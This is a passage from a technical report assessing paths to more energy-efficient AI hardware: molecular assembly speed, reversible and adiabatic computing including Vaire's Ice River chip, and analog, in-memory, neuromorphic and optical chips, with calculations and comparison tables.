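The company's papers focus on yields, so any estimate of building time must assume a speed. Each transfer involves choosing a tool, clearing two sites, removing the iodine cap, making several approaches with an image after each, and checking the result with another molecule. An STM image commonly takes minutes, so one hour per transfer is a reasonable guess for careful manual work, though the actual time could be several times longer or shorter.

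The table shows what that would mean for a 1,000-atom part, Drexler's arm and his sample computer, if every transfer succeeded and added two carbon atoms.

| Time per transfer | 1,000-atom part | Arm of 4 million atoms | Computer of 11 billion atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour (assumed present speed) | 3 weeks | 230 years | 640,000 years |
| 1 minute | 8 hours | 4 years | 11,000 years |
| 0.1 seconds (a fast automated microscope) | 50 seconds | 2 days | 18 years |
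| 1 microsecond (Drexler's target) | 0.5 milliseconds | 2 seconds | 1.6 hours |

A patient team could build the 1,000-atom part if reliability improves, but not the arm at anything like the present speed. Making one arm would take about 230 microscopes running nonstop for a year. Automation would help a great deal, and there has already been some progress. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory have developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules.

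A faster microscope would soon run out of tools, because each tool molecule can deliver its carbon only once. Barrera and colleagues mention a scanning area of 10 by 7 micrometres. If usable molecules stood 100 nanometres apart, that area would hold 7,000, enough to place 14,000 carbon atoms. At ten transfers a second, the microscope would use them all in under 12 minutes. The molecules could be packed closer together, but only until their images of the broad tip began to overlap. To build the arm, the operator would have to move to a fresh area nearly 300 times or find a way to reload used tools in place.

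## Reversible computing in theory and on test chips

Engineers have built reversible logic from ordinary silicon transistors since the 1990s, in the same kinds of factory that make conventional chips, so it doesn't require atomically precise parts. The most advanced of these chips uses about 30% less energy than a conventional equivalent, while its makers hope to cut energy use by a factor of 4,000. Most of the shortfall seems to come from the power supply, which has to recover energy from the logic and return it on the next cycle.

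### Computing without erasing

A reversible gate has as many outputs as inputs, and every input pattern leads to a different output pattern, as ACM Ubiquity's *Is Computing in Reverse the Next Big Thing?* explains. One example is the Fredkin gate, or controlled swap, which swaps two inputs if its control input is 1 and leaves them unchanged if it is 0.

| Control in | A in | B in | Control out | A out | B out |
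|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

No two rows have the same outputs, and a second Fredkin gate after the first would restore the inputs. When B is 0, the last output is 1 only if the control and A are both 1, so the gate can replace an AND gate. The other two outputs preserve the information that an ordinary AND gate loses.

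These leftover outputs pile up, and a program that used a billion gates could leave a billion or more unwanted bits. Erasing them would cancel the benefit. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM found a way to avoid erasing them. The computer runs the program and keeps all the leftovers. It then copies the answer into blank memory, a step that is reversible because the memory held only zeros. Finally, it runs the program backwards, which turns the leftovers back into blank memory and leaves only the input and the answer.

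The computer will eventually have to erase the answer too, but the answer can be tiny compared with the amount of computation. For example, multiplying a list of 1,000 numbers by a table of a million weights takes a million multiplications and additions but produces only 1,000 results. At 8 bits per result, erasing them all means erasing 0.008 bits per multiplication and addition, compared with the roughly 20 bits assumed in the usual estimate of the Landauer ceiling.

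### The cost in time and memory

Running a program forwards and then backwards takes about twice as long as only running it forwards, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). It also takes a lot of memory, because the leftover data grows with the length of the program. In 1989 Bennett showed how to save memory by keeping only a few checkpoints (copies of the computer's complete state) and recomputing the rest when needed.

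*Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing* (Thumann and Soloveichik, 2026) analyses this trade-off for a program that runs as a chain of stages. With Bennett's method, each extra checkpoint doubles the program length that the memory can handle but triples the number of steps. The table applies the paper's formulas to a 1,024-stage program.

| Method | Checkpoints in memory at once | Steps, forwards and backwards | Checkpoints erased |
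|---|---|---|---|
| Erase each old checkpoint | 2 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| Keep everything, then run backwards | 1,024 | 2,047 | 0 |
| Bennett's checkpoint method | 11 | 59,049 | 0 |

With 11 checkpoints, avoiding all erasure takes 58 times as many steps as the simple method. Every step dissipates some energy at any practical speed, so a machine with limited memory will often dissipate less energy overall if it erases occasionally. Thumann and Soloveichik prove that the best schedule for a long program repeats a reversible block followed by one erasure. The ideal block length depends on how much more energy an erasure takes than a reversible step.

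Suppose an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a reversible step. If a reversible step uses one unit, erasing after every stage uses nine units per stage. The best schedule uses 4.25 units per stage with room for four checkpoints, and about two with unlimited memory. These schedules reduce energy use by a factor of 2.1 to 4.5, which is less than the eightfold difference between an erasure and a reversible step. A chip built from very efficient reversible gates can therefore lose much of the gates' advantage.

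### Charging a wire slowly

Preserving information saves little energy unless the circuit can also recover its electric charge. A conventional gate connects a capacitor directly to the supply voltage, which wastes ½CV² of energy no matter how good the transistor is. Adiabatic circuits instead raise the supply voltage gradually, so the capacitor's voltage stays close to it.

If the ramp lasts a time T, the charge CV flows as a steady current of CV/T. That current heats the transistor's resistance R, and the total heat is

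(CV/T)² × R × T = (RC/T)CV².

This holds when T is much longer than RC, the circuit's natural response time. When the supply ramps down again, most of the charge flows back into it. Doubling the length of the ramp halves the loss.

A conventional switch wastes 245 attojoules each time it charges a wire and gate with a capacitance of 1 femtofarad from a 0.7-volt supply. If the transistor's resistance is 10 kilohms, the time constant RC is 10 picoseconds, and an adiabatic switch that ramps the voltage up over one nanosecond wastes only 4.9 attojoules, one-fiftieth as much. But the conventional switch settles to within 1% of its final voltage in about 50 picoseconds, so the adiabatic switch is about 20 times slower.

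Slow chips can still deliver high total speed if the work divides well among many of them, as much AI work does. Halving a reversible chip's clock speed cuts its power to a quarter and its energy per operation to half, so two chips at half speed do the work of one at full speed for half the power. Hannah Earley, co-founder of the British start-up Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy by a factor of four, which is true of each chip's power. Quanta Magazine reports that cooler chips can sit closer together, which shortens the wires between them.

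A longer ramp also gives the transistors more time to leak current. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, writes the loss of a real circuit as the adiabatic term, plus leakage power multiplied by T, plus a fixed residue from effects such as the transistor's threshold voltage. If the example circuit leaks one nanoampere and has no fixed residue, the losses are:

| Ramp time | Loss in resistance | Loss from leakage | Total | Improvement over conventional switching |
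|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ns | 49 aJ | 0.07 aJ | 49 aJ | 5-fold |
| 1 ns | 4.9 aJ | 0.7 aJ | 5.6 aJ | 44-fold |
| 2.6 ns | 1.9 aJ | 1.8 aJ | 3.7 aJ | 66-fold |
| 10 ns | 0.5 aJ | 7 aJ | 7.5 aJ | 33-fold |
| 100 ns | 0.05 aJ | 70 aJ | 70 aJ | 3.5-fold |

With these transistors, no ramp can reduce the loss more than about 66-fold. The minimum loss falls only with the square root of the leakage, so a 4,000-fold reduction would need about 3,700 times less leakage and ramps of around 160 nanoseconds.

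According to Thornton, an adiabatic circuit that erases a bit has no path for returning the charge, so the circuit has to dump it. This loses the energy of a full switching event, which he puts at about a million times the Landauer limit in present CMOS. In his view, reversible logic therefore becomes useful long before chips get near that limit.

Adiabatic logic also charges every node on every clock cycle, whereas a conventional circuit uses switching energy only where a value changes. If a tenth of the nodes change in each cycle, the adiabatic version must recover more than nine-tenths of its energy to use less than the conventional one. Thornton expects the technique to suit repetitive calculations that keep the hardware busy, but not general-purpose processors.

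### Vaire's Ice River chip

The recovered charge has to go somewhere until the next cycle. Designers usually send it to a resonator, in which energy passes back and forth between an inductor (typically a coil of wire) and the capacitance of the chip. Any energy the resonator loses adds to the system's total energy use. The *SRC CSR white paper*, an undated proposal for a project led by the physicist and computer scientist Michael Frank, called this loss the commercial "deal-killer" for earlier adiabatic designs.

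Frank now works at Vaire, which tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. The chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Frank says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic and a resonant power supply on one piece of silicon.

Vaire measures its results with a recovery factor, the energy that passes through the logic in a cycle divided by the energy lost. Its white paper, *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing*, defines the share of energy saved as one minus the inverse of this factor but gives no measurements. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, which retells a report from the trade publication EE Times, gives measured factors of 1.41 for an adder (a saving of 29%) and 1.77 for a plain array of capacitors (a saving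 of 44%). The article has careless errors, such as a heading that gives 1.77 as 177, but its figure for the adder agrees with the saving reported in Science News.

The capacitor array contains no logic that could erase a bit, but it still lost 56% of its energy in every cycle, compared with 71% for the adder. Most of the loss therefore probably came from the resonator and the wires that distribute its signal, and perfect reversible logic on the same supply would have saved no more than 44%. Simulations had predicted 50%, according to Clarke's *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*.

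Ice River ran at 500 megahertz and used a 22-nanometre process, which is several generations old. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the baseline as a standard square-wave driver. If that driver ran the same circuits, the saving over an adder designed for conventional operation could be much smaller or disappear, because a conventional adder uses energy only where values change. Earley told Clarke that Vaire had deliberately kept the logic simple and unoptimized, and that its second chip would aim for competitive performance, power and area. Vaire's website lists articles up to September 2026, and none of them announces that chip. FirstPrinciples reports that the company plans a competitive product for 2027 or 2028.

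### From 1.41 to 4,000

Vaire's long-term goal is an AI processor nearly 4,000 times as energy-efficient as conventional ones, according to eeNews Europe's *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*. In an interview quoted by Boing Boing's *Breakthrough in reversible computing technology promises to solve the computing industry's energy crisis* (2025), Earley said this could take 10 to 15 years.

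A recovery factor of 1.41 is about equal to one year of improvement in conventional chips at their long-run rate of 40% a year. Raising it to 4,000 in 10 to 15 years would take improvements of 70% to 120% a year. The energy lost per cycle would have to fall from 71% to 0.025%.

Vaire proposes to solve this with a resonator that has a tiny vibrating mechanical part, and expects it to recover 99.97% of the energy. Even if it does, the resonator's losses would limit the gain to about 3,300-fold, before counting any losses in the logic. The 4,000-fold goal therefore assumes that the resonator, transistors and wiring all become nearly lossless.

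If a Rubin GPU became 4,000 times more efficient, it would perform about 3 × 10^16 8-bit FLOP per joule. That is around 25 times the estimated ceiling for conventional CMOS, but below even the most cautious estimate of the Landauer ceiling.

### Why earlier test chips did not scale

Other programmes made working chips before Vaire did. DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen programmes that have made adiabatic CMOS test chips. Many of the chips worked as expected, but no programme went on to build one large enough to be commercially useful. He describes the field as caught in an "infinite loop" in which each project ends with a list of limitations, the next funders accept them as reasonable risks, and the result is another test chip.

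DeBenedictis, who runs the computing company Zettaflops, blames the inductors. If a conventional chip uses 100 watts, its reversible replacement still has to move roughly 100 watts into the logic and back out, about a billion times a second in his example. The saving depends entirely on the power supply losing little of that energy along the way.

He calculated how well copper inductors could do this if they lay directly above the logic of a 100-watt chip one centimetre square. Even if nothing else on the chip wasted energy, zigzag wires would cut energy use at most 6-fold and spirals at most 13-fold. Because losses add, combining the spirals with the 66-fold logic of the earlier example would give at most an 11-fold improvement. DeBenedictis cites a rule of thumb that a new technology has to be about ten times better to displace an established one, so an 11-fold improvement leaves almost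 no margin.

Slowing the clock reduces the heat in the transistors, but resistance in a given copper coil then wastes a larger share of the energy in each cycle. Designers therefore can't eliminate the losses just by slowing the whole system, even though the formula for the logic alone suggests they could.

The diagnosis fits Ice River's results, where the supply seems to account for most of the loss, but this does not prove that inductors caused every earlier project to fail. DeBenedictis lists other difficulties reported in those projects, including leakage, extra chip area and immature design tools. He also has his own inductor design to promote. He told Science News that Vaire is "much closer" to a useful reversible chip than anyone before it.

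### Superconducting inductors

DeBenedictis proposes replacing copper with superconducting "kinetic" inductors, which store energy in the motion of the charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. They have no ordinary resistance, and they can sit close together because they don't rely on magnetic fields that spread into their neighbours. In his simulation of a supply using these inductors with changing data, the system recycled about 29/30 of the energy, a recovery factor of 30.

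His best candidate is Horse Ridge, a small controller chip for quantum computers that already has to be kept cold. It is four millimetres square and gives off between 10 and 165 milliwatts at 4 kelvins. One layer of kinetic inductors over the same area could handle an estimated 425 milliwatts at one gigahertz. Recycling energy on the chip would reduce the heat the refrigerator must remove, and smoother voltage changes should also disturb the quantum bits less.

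Converting a leading AI accelerator would be much harder. DeBenedictis estimates that NVIDIA's B200, from the generation before Rubin, would need hundreds of layers of inductors. He suggests borrowing the methods that flash-memory makers use to stack many layers cheaply, but nobody has made a stack of inductors like that.

Cooling would also use up much of the gain. Removing one joule of heat at 4 kelvins and releasing it at 300 takes at least 74 joules of work, so each joule the chip wastes raises total energy use by at least 75 joules. With a recovery factor of 30 and an ideal refrigerator, the cold chip would use 2.5 times as much energy as the original one at room temperature. DeBenedictis expects cold transistors to work at 0.4 volts instead of 1, which would cut switching energy by another factor of 6.25 and produce a 2.5-fold saving overall. A refrigerator that needed three times as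 much work as the ideal one would eliminate that saving.

Operating at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, looks much better. Each joule lost as heat then takes at least 3.9 joules in total, including cooling, and the same recovery factor and voltage would cut energy use by up to 48-fold. DeBenedictis notes that suitable superconductors exist and cites a spiral inductor made from one, with losses low enough for a gain of roughly 1,000-fold. That inductor was used in an ion-trap quantum computer, which needs far less power than an AI chip.

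### Logic made from superconductors

Another approach replaces the transistors too. In a quantum flux parametron, a small superconducting loop stores a bit as the direction of a circulating current, and magnetic fields gradually move the loop from one state to another. Despite the device's name, the bit is classical. Thornton found that this technology has the most developed open design tools of any adiabatic logic.

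Tang, Ray and Crutchfield (2026), in *Momentum-Driven Reversible Logic Accelerates Efficient Irreversible Universal Computation*, simulated two ways to perform a NAND operation with a coupled pair of these devices. The older method, which moves the circuit's state slowly enough for it to settle at each stage, used an average of 53.6 kT per elementary operation. The new method lets the state's momentum carry it to its destination. The NAND operation flips the first bit if the second is 1, which is reversible, but sets the first bit to 1 if the second is 0, which erases the first bit's previous value.

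With random inputs, this loses half a bit on average, so the theoretical minimum is 0.35 kT. The simulated gates used 10 to 100 times the minimum or slightly more, but the momentum method was faster and more reliable than the older one without using more energy. This weakens the assumption that efficient logic must always be slow. But the result comes from a simulation of a single pair of devices, and a large circuit would have to control the momentum in all its parts at once.

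At 4 kelvins, 53.6 kT is 3 × 10^-21 joules, almost exactly the Landauer limit at room temperature. Including the energy used for cooling, the total would be 0.22 attojoules with an ideal refrigerator and about 2.2 with one ten times worse. Even the higher figure is 14 to 23 times less than the 30–50 attojoules a single modern transistor uses in a full switching cycle. The saving is substantial but far less than a millionfold, and the comparison leaves out the links to warm memory and the rest of the computer. Superconducting circuits are also bulky. DeBenedictis's example process has a minimum wire width of 0.8 micrometres, dozens of times the width of the finest wires on a leading silicon chip.

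### Physics, devices, tools or money

No known physical law sets a minimum energy for a reversible step, so Cannell exempted reversible computers from his efficiency limit. But reversible computing requires much more time and memory, which may limit its benefits to calculations with simple, repetitive structure. Matrix multiplication, the main work of an AI chip, fits that description well.

Design tools have been an obstacle, but they are improving, and improving them doesn't require a new factory. Most adiabatic circuits are still drawn by hand. Thornton's program automatically converts an ordinary circuit description into a verified adiabatic circuit, choosing among designs by how much energy they use. On 19 circuits that he had not used during development, optional passes improved 15, and the best version typically used 9% less energy than the program's default output. This figure compares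 two adiabatic circuits, so it doesn't measure the gain over conventional CMOS, and it excludes the power supply. An advanced AI could probably take over this work early, since a computer can check each design.

Reversible computing has had little funding by the standards of the chip industry. Vaire had announced $4.5 million by July 2024, according to Clarke. But the dozen earlier test chips suggest that more of the same funding would mostly produce more test chips. The finished product would also be hard to justify economically. A 2.3-kilowatt GPU running for five years uses about 100,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $10,000 at 10 cents each. If replacing it took 20 slow reversible chips that used no electricity, the saving would cover only about $500 for each of the 19 extra chips. Buyers would accept worse terms if they could get more chips but no more power, or if automated factories made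 chips very cheap.

The devices are therefore the main obstacle, especially the resonator and, to a lesser extent, transistor leakage. An AI could search for better designs in simulation, but somebody would have to make and measure each promising resonator.

A convincing demonstration would be a reversible chip that multiplies large matrices using at most a tenth of the energy of the best conventional design made with the same factory process, at the same total speed. The measurement would have to include the power supply and any cooling. A chip ten times larger would also have to do about as well, because earlier projects stopped at the stage of scaling up. To make gains of thousands of times credible, engineers would also need to run the chip at several speeds. If each halving of the clock speed nearly halved the energy per operation, further gains would be within reach. If the gain leveled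 off at 10 or 20 times, the power supply or leakage would already have become the limit.

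## Analog, in-memory and neuromorphic chips

Other chip designers are trying to save energy by calculating less precisely and keeping each number where it is needed, rather than by making logic reversible. This approach suits neural networks, which tolerate small arithmetic errors and use much of their energy moving data. Existing factories can make many of these chips, so the chips could raise efficiency sooner than molecular computers could. But the largest gains their designers cite come from simulations and projections, and measured efficiency is much closer to that of GPUs.

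### Multiplying with a grid of memory cells

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying lists of inputs by tables of weights. In-memory computing does this multiplication inside the memory that holds the weights. The usual design is a crossbar, a grid of wires with a memory cell at each crossing. Each cell stores a weight as a conductance, which measures how easily current flows through it. In phase-change memory, for example, heat switches a speck of material between a disordered state that conducts poorly and a crystalline state that conducts well.

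The chip applies each input as a voltage to one row of the grid. By Ohm's law, the current through a cell equals the voltage times the conductance, so each cell does a multiplication. The currents in a column flow into one wire, which adds them up. A conductance can't be negative, so designers encode each weight with a pair of cells and subtract one current from the other, as *Toward Software-Equivalent Accuracy on Transformer-Based Deep Neural Networks With Analog Memory Devices* explains.

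Suppose a network has to calculate 3x₁ + x₂ and −2x₁ + 4x₂ for the inputs x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 2. Let one unit of weight be 10 microsiemens and one unit of input be 0.1 volts, so that one unit of output is 1 microampere.

| | First output | Second output, positive cells | Second output, negative cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 30 µS gives 3 µA | 0 | 20 µS gives 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 10 µS gives 2 µA | 40 µS gives 8 µA | 0 |
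| Column total | 5 µA | 8 µA | 2 µA |

The first output is 5 and the second is 8 − 2 = 6, both correct. All the multiplications happen at once, and the weights stay in place. The cells dissipate 2.5 microwatts. If the current flows for 10 nanoseconds, they use 25 femtojoules for four multiplications and four additions, or about 3 femtojoules per operation. A Rubin GPU at its 8-bit peak uses about 130 femtojoules per operation.

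### What reduces the gain

The example's 3 femtojoules per operation cover only the cells. The rest of the computer is digital, so converters must turn each column's current into a number. IBM's HERMES chip has 64 arrays of 256 by 256 cells, and each array has 256 converters, according to *Deep neural network inference with a 64-core in-memory compute chip*. With 256 rows, one conversion serves 512 operations. If a conversion took 2 picojoules, it would add about 4 femtojoules to each operation, more than the cells use.

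Larger arrays would spread the converter's energy use over more operations, but voltage drops along a long wire, so distant cells give wrong results. *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models* (Leroux, Manea and colleagues, 2025) limits its arrays to 64 by 64 cells for this reason. At that size, the same converter would add 16 femtojoules per operation.

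Greater precision also takes more energy. The exact sum of 256 products of 4-bit numbers takes 16 bits, more than any practical converter in such an array can read. Where thermal noise sets the limit, each extra bit roughly quadruples the energy needed, by the same counting rule that Cannell applied to synapses. Katti and colleagues list 9.8 × 10^12 operations per joule for HERMES's fast mode and 2.5 × 10^12 for its more precise mode.

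Stored weights also change over time. IBM researchers programmed ALBERT, a small language model with 7.1 million distinct weights, into 28.3 million phase-change cells on one chip. Its average accuracy was 1.8% below the digital version's, according to *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model*. Over 30 days, drift in the cells' conductance reduced accuracy by about another 5%, though recalibration cut that loss to less than 1%.

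Finally, a language model stores new data each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). Phase-change and similar cells suit fixed weights, but they are too slow, use too much energy and wear out too quickly for data that the chip must rewrite at every step.

### The effect on a whole system

Even perfect multiplication saves only the energy that multiplication was using. If a fraction f of a system's energy goes to an operation that becomes g times cheaper, the whole system improves by a factor of

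1 / (1 − f + f/g).

If multiplication uses half the energy and its energy use falls 100-fold, the total falls from 1 to 0.5 + 0.005 = 0.505, so efficiency improves 1.98-fold.

| Share of energy affected | 10 times cheaper | 100 times cheaper | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8-fold | 1.98-fold | 2-fold |
| 90% | 5.3-fold | 9.2-fold | 10-fold |
| 99% | 9.2-fold | 50-fold | 100-fold |

A whole system can become a hundred times more energy-efficient only if at least 99% of its energy goes to the part that improves. Multiplication alone will rarely account for that much. In-memory computing is attractive mainly because it also avoids fetching the weights, so it affects a larger share of the energy use.

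### Simulated circuits for attention

Leroux and colleagues applied the idea to attention, the step in which a language model compares the current token with earlier ones. A GPU must fetch the stored data about earlier tokens again for each new token. In the proposed design, the data stay in gain cells, which hold numbers as electric charge and take 10 nanoseconds to write. One array does the first multiplication and passes its results to a second array as pulses of varying length, so the chip needs no digital conversion between the two.

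In circuit simulations at the scale of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, attention used 70,000 times less energy than on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Each layer has 12 attention heads working in parallel, and the simulated design needs 6.1 nanojoules per token for each head, or about 23 femtojoules per operation. The ratio implies that the GPU used about 5 millijoules per token for all 12 heads. Fetching the same data from recent high-bandwidth memory, as 16-bit numbers, would take only about 0.09 millijoules. Most of the GPU's energy probably went to overhead, because the task was far too small to keep it busy. The simulated circuits would still use about 1,200 times less energy than the fetching alone.

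The comparison also covers only attention. In the preprint, Leroux and colleagues explain that they left the layers on either side of it out of their GPU measurements because their own circuits don't perform them. If attention used a third of a model's energy, cutting that to zero would make the whole model only 1.5 times as energy-efficient. In the new design, digital control and routing use 4 of the 6.1 nanojoules, so better analog cells could not save much more.

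Leakage would be a problem in a full model. The simulated silicon cells lose most of their charge in 5 milliseconds. That is long enough if attention is the only step, because processing 1,024 tokens then takes less than a millisecond. If the other layers raised the time per token to one millisecond, the cells would have to hold their data for about a second. Transistors made from oxide semiconductors can do that, but they are a less mature technology.

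The simulated network averaged 41.8% accuracy on standard tests, compared with 43.0% for the public version of GPT-2. The gap was wider for a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters (51.7% versus 55.1%), which Leroux and colleagues attribute to differences in how long the models were trained.

### Measured results on real models

IBM's analog chips are the most thoroughly tested. In 2023 its researchers ran a speech-transcription network with 45 million weights on five of them. The best chip reached 12.4 trillion operations per joule, according to *Advanced Design for High-Performance and AI Chips*, about 1.6 times a Rubin GPU's peak 8-bit efficiency. IBM made it with an older 14-nanometre process, so a newer version might do better. But *An analog-AI chip for energy-efficient speech recognition and transcription* notes that the chip lacks the digital cores and working memory that a commercial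 product would need. Adding them would reduce some of its efficiency advantage.

IBM's NorthPole is a digital chip that keeps all its weights in memory beside the processing units. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes IBM's test of an 8-billion-parameter language model on 84 NorthPole cards in six servers. The servers drew 10 kilowatts and produced 10,341 tokens a second, or 0.97 joules per token. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so the system used about 60 picojoules per operation.

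GPUs can be much more efficient when they serve many users at once. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured 0.151 joules per token for a model with 32 billion parameters on an NVIDIA B200, or 2.4 picojoules per operation. This covers only the GPUs, which they estimate use 50–70% of a datacenter's energy. Including the rest would raise the figure to 3.4–4.7 picojoules, still at least 12 times less than NorthPole's.

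The comparison puts NorthPole at a disadvantage because it uses a 12-nanometre process and gives each of its 28 users a new token every 2.8 milliseconds. The B200 reached its figure with batches of up to 512 requests, which make each user wait longer, so NorthPole's clearest advantage is its speed per user.

Its power budget also illustrates the system-level problem. The cards draw less than 55 watts each, or in total at most 4.6 of the system's 10 kilowatts. Even if they used no electricity, the system would be less than twice as efficient. On-chip memory also takes up a lot of space. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a model with 120 billion parameters would need 440 cards.

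### Spikes and sparsity

Neuromorphic chips imitate nervous systems by storing weights beside the circuits that use them and by having artificial neurons communicate through brief signals called spikes. A neuron adds up the spikes it receives and sends one of its own when the total passes a threshold. Between spikes, it triggers no calculations in the neurons it sends to.

A spiking chip saves energy only if most neurons are silent or most connections are missing. If a tenth of the neurons are active and a tenth of the possible connections exist, the chip performs 1% of the multiplications needed for a fully active, fully connected network. But it must also route each spike. If that made every operation use five times as much energy, the chip would save energy only when it skipped more than 80% of the work.

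Intel's Loihi 2 is one of the most advanced neuromorphic chips. New Electronics' *Intel builds world's largest neuromorphic system* reports that a large machine built from these chips performs up to 15 × 10^12 operations per joule, twice the peak 8-bit efficiency of a Rubin GPU. The figure assumes a network with as few as 10% of the possible connections. If it includes the operations skipped because connections are missing, as that assumption suggests, the chips actually perform closer to 1.5 × 10^12 operations per joule.

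Loihi 2 has also run a small language model designed to avoid ordinary matrix multiplication. An H100 running the same model used at least 14 times as much energy per generated token, according to *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025). However, the paper concentrates on devices that process one request at a time, which is when GPUs are least efficient. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that processing 64 requests together instead of one cut an H100's energy per token by a factor of 43 to 47. If the H100 in the Loihi comparison was handling a single request and would benefit as much from batching, it could use about a third as much energy per token as Loihi 2.

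In another test, Loihi 2's energy advantage depended heavily on how the other computer was run. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) compared Loihi 2 with a small NVIDIA Jetson computer on a network that removes noise from audio. Loihi 2 used 1,128 microjoules per time step. The Jetson used 36,528 when it processed one step at a time, about 32 times as much, but 3,720 when it processed ten together, about three times as much. The Jetson also used 32-bit arithmetic, while Loihi 2 used 8-bit weights.

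The larger advantage applies to devices such as hearing aids and drones, which often can't wait for a batch of inputs. Datacenters, by contrast, have thousands of requests to combine into batches. Katti and colleagues expect neuromorphic chips to remain mostly in sensors, robots and other small devices in the near term.

### Computing with light and noise

Optical computers can multiply by passing light through a filter. *Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Microsoft. In it, 16 tiny lights represent the inputs and a grid of adjustable pixels holds the weights. Light detectors add up the results, and analog electronics feed the sums back to the lights until the signals settle.

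The prototype holds 256 weights, or 4,096 if it runs 16 small networks in turn. It classified handwritten digits and pictures of clothing about as accurately as its digital simulation. But most of the network was still digital. In the 256-weight version, a conventional computer used 12,544 weights to prepare each image for the optical part.

The paper's figure of 2 femtojoules per operation is a projection for an 800-watt machine with 100 million weights, about 390,000 times as many as the prototype has. That would make the machine around 65 times as energy-efficient as a Rubin GPU at its 8-bit peak. But it is designed for networks that repeat the same calculation until the answer settles, which took about nine rounds in these tests. If an ordinary network could do the same task in one round, the advantage would fall to about sevenfold.

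Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise as part of the calculation instead of spending energy to suppress it. The start-up Normal Computing made one called CN101 in June 2025 and first tested it that August. It is meant for diffusion models, which gradually turn random noise into images or video. In *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), ARIA, the British research agency that funds the project, describes a thousandfold gain in efficiency as a target for later chips. ARIA gives no measured efficiency for CN101 and says it is unclear how far the approach can scale. Diffusion models also run a large neural network at each step, so making only the random part more efficient would save little energy.

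The table puts these results in order of energy per operation.

| Hardware | Task | Energy per operation | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NorthPole | 8-billion-parameter language model | 60 pJ | Measured, whole servers |
| NVIDIA B200 | 32-billion-parameter language model | 2.4 pJ | Measured, GPU only |
| HERMES | Multiplication inside the chip | 0.1–0.4 pJ | Chip-level rate |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 8-bit arithmetic | 0.13 pJ | Calculated from peak speed and reported power |
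| IBM speech chip | Speech transcription | 0.08 pJ | Measured, chip only, some digital work excluded |
| Loihi 2 | Sparse networks | 0.07 pJ | Intel's best case, probably counting skipped work |
| Gain-cell attention | Attention in GPT-2 | 0.023 pJ | Circuit simulation |
| Microsoft's optical computer | Future machine with 100 million weights | 0.002 pJ | Projection |

The two highest figures are for complete language models, and the two lowest are for hardware that nobody has built, so much of the apparent progress down the table comes from leaving out parts of a working system.

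### Training large models

Researchers usually train models for these chips on GPUs. DeBole and colleagues needed eight H100s for up to two weeks to adapt their model to NorthPole's lower precision. Kalinin and colleagues trained theirs in a digital simulation of the optical machine.

Training is harder because it changes every weight many times by tiny amounts. If an analog cell has 16 levels between −1 and 1, neighbouring levels are 0.13 apart. If each training step changes a weight by 0.0006, it would take more than 200 steps in the same direction to reach the next level. The system could keep and update a precise digital copy of each weight, but it would then have to store and move the data that in-memory computing was supposed to keep in place.

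The potential saving is also smaller, because training reuses each weight for a whole batch of text. In the GPT-3 example that Mamaluy and colleagues use, a batch contains about a million tokens, so fetching weights uses negligible energy per operation. They conclude that GPUs and similar chips still have the advantage in training large models.

*Material to system-level benchmarking of CMOS-integrated RRAM with ultra-fast switching* cites predictions that analog in-memory chips could train networks 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently than GPUs. None of the measured results above comes close to supporting that for a large model. Even if the chips never trained anything, AI developers could benefit from running models on them, because that would free GPUs and electricity for training.

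### A leap or a continuation?

Mamaluy and colleagues set a target of 1 to 100 femtojoules per operation for future AI hardware, which they describe as 100 to 10,000 times below today's systems. They assume that today's systems use 10 to 100 picojoules. That is reasonable for a GPU serving few users, but the B200 that Chung and colleagues measured used only 2.4 picojoules. Compared with that chip, the target is a gain of 24 to 2,400 times. If conventional chips could keep improving at the long-run rate of 40% a year, they would reach the smaller gain in about nine years and the larger one in about 23.

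The lower end of the target is also very close to the estimated ceiling for CMOS at 8-bit precision. Complete success would therefore bring AI hardware to about the best that conventional chips might ever achieve, which is still far from the Landauer limit. The US Department of Energy's roadmap, which Mamaluy and colleagues cite, aims for a hundredfold improvement in ten years and a thousandfold improvement in twenty. The twenty-year goal requires an improvement of 41% a year, almost exactly the historical trend.

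On present evidence, these chips look like a way to continue past progress. Ordinary GPUs are still improving too. Chung and colleagues found that a B200 typically used 35% less energy than an H100 for the same language model at the same response speed. A new design would have to beat the GPUs on sale when it is ready, several years after its designers chose which GPU to measure it against.

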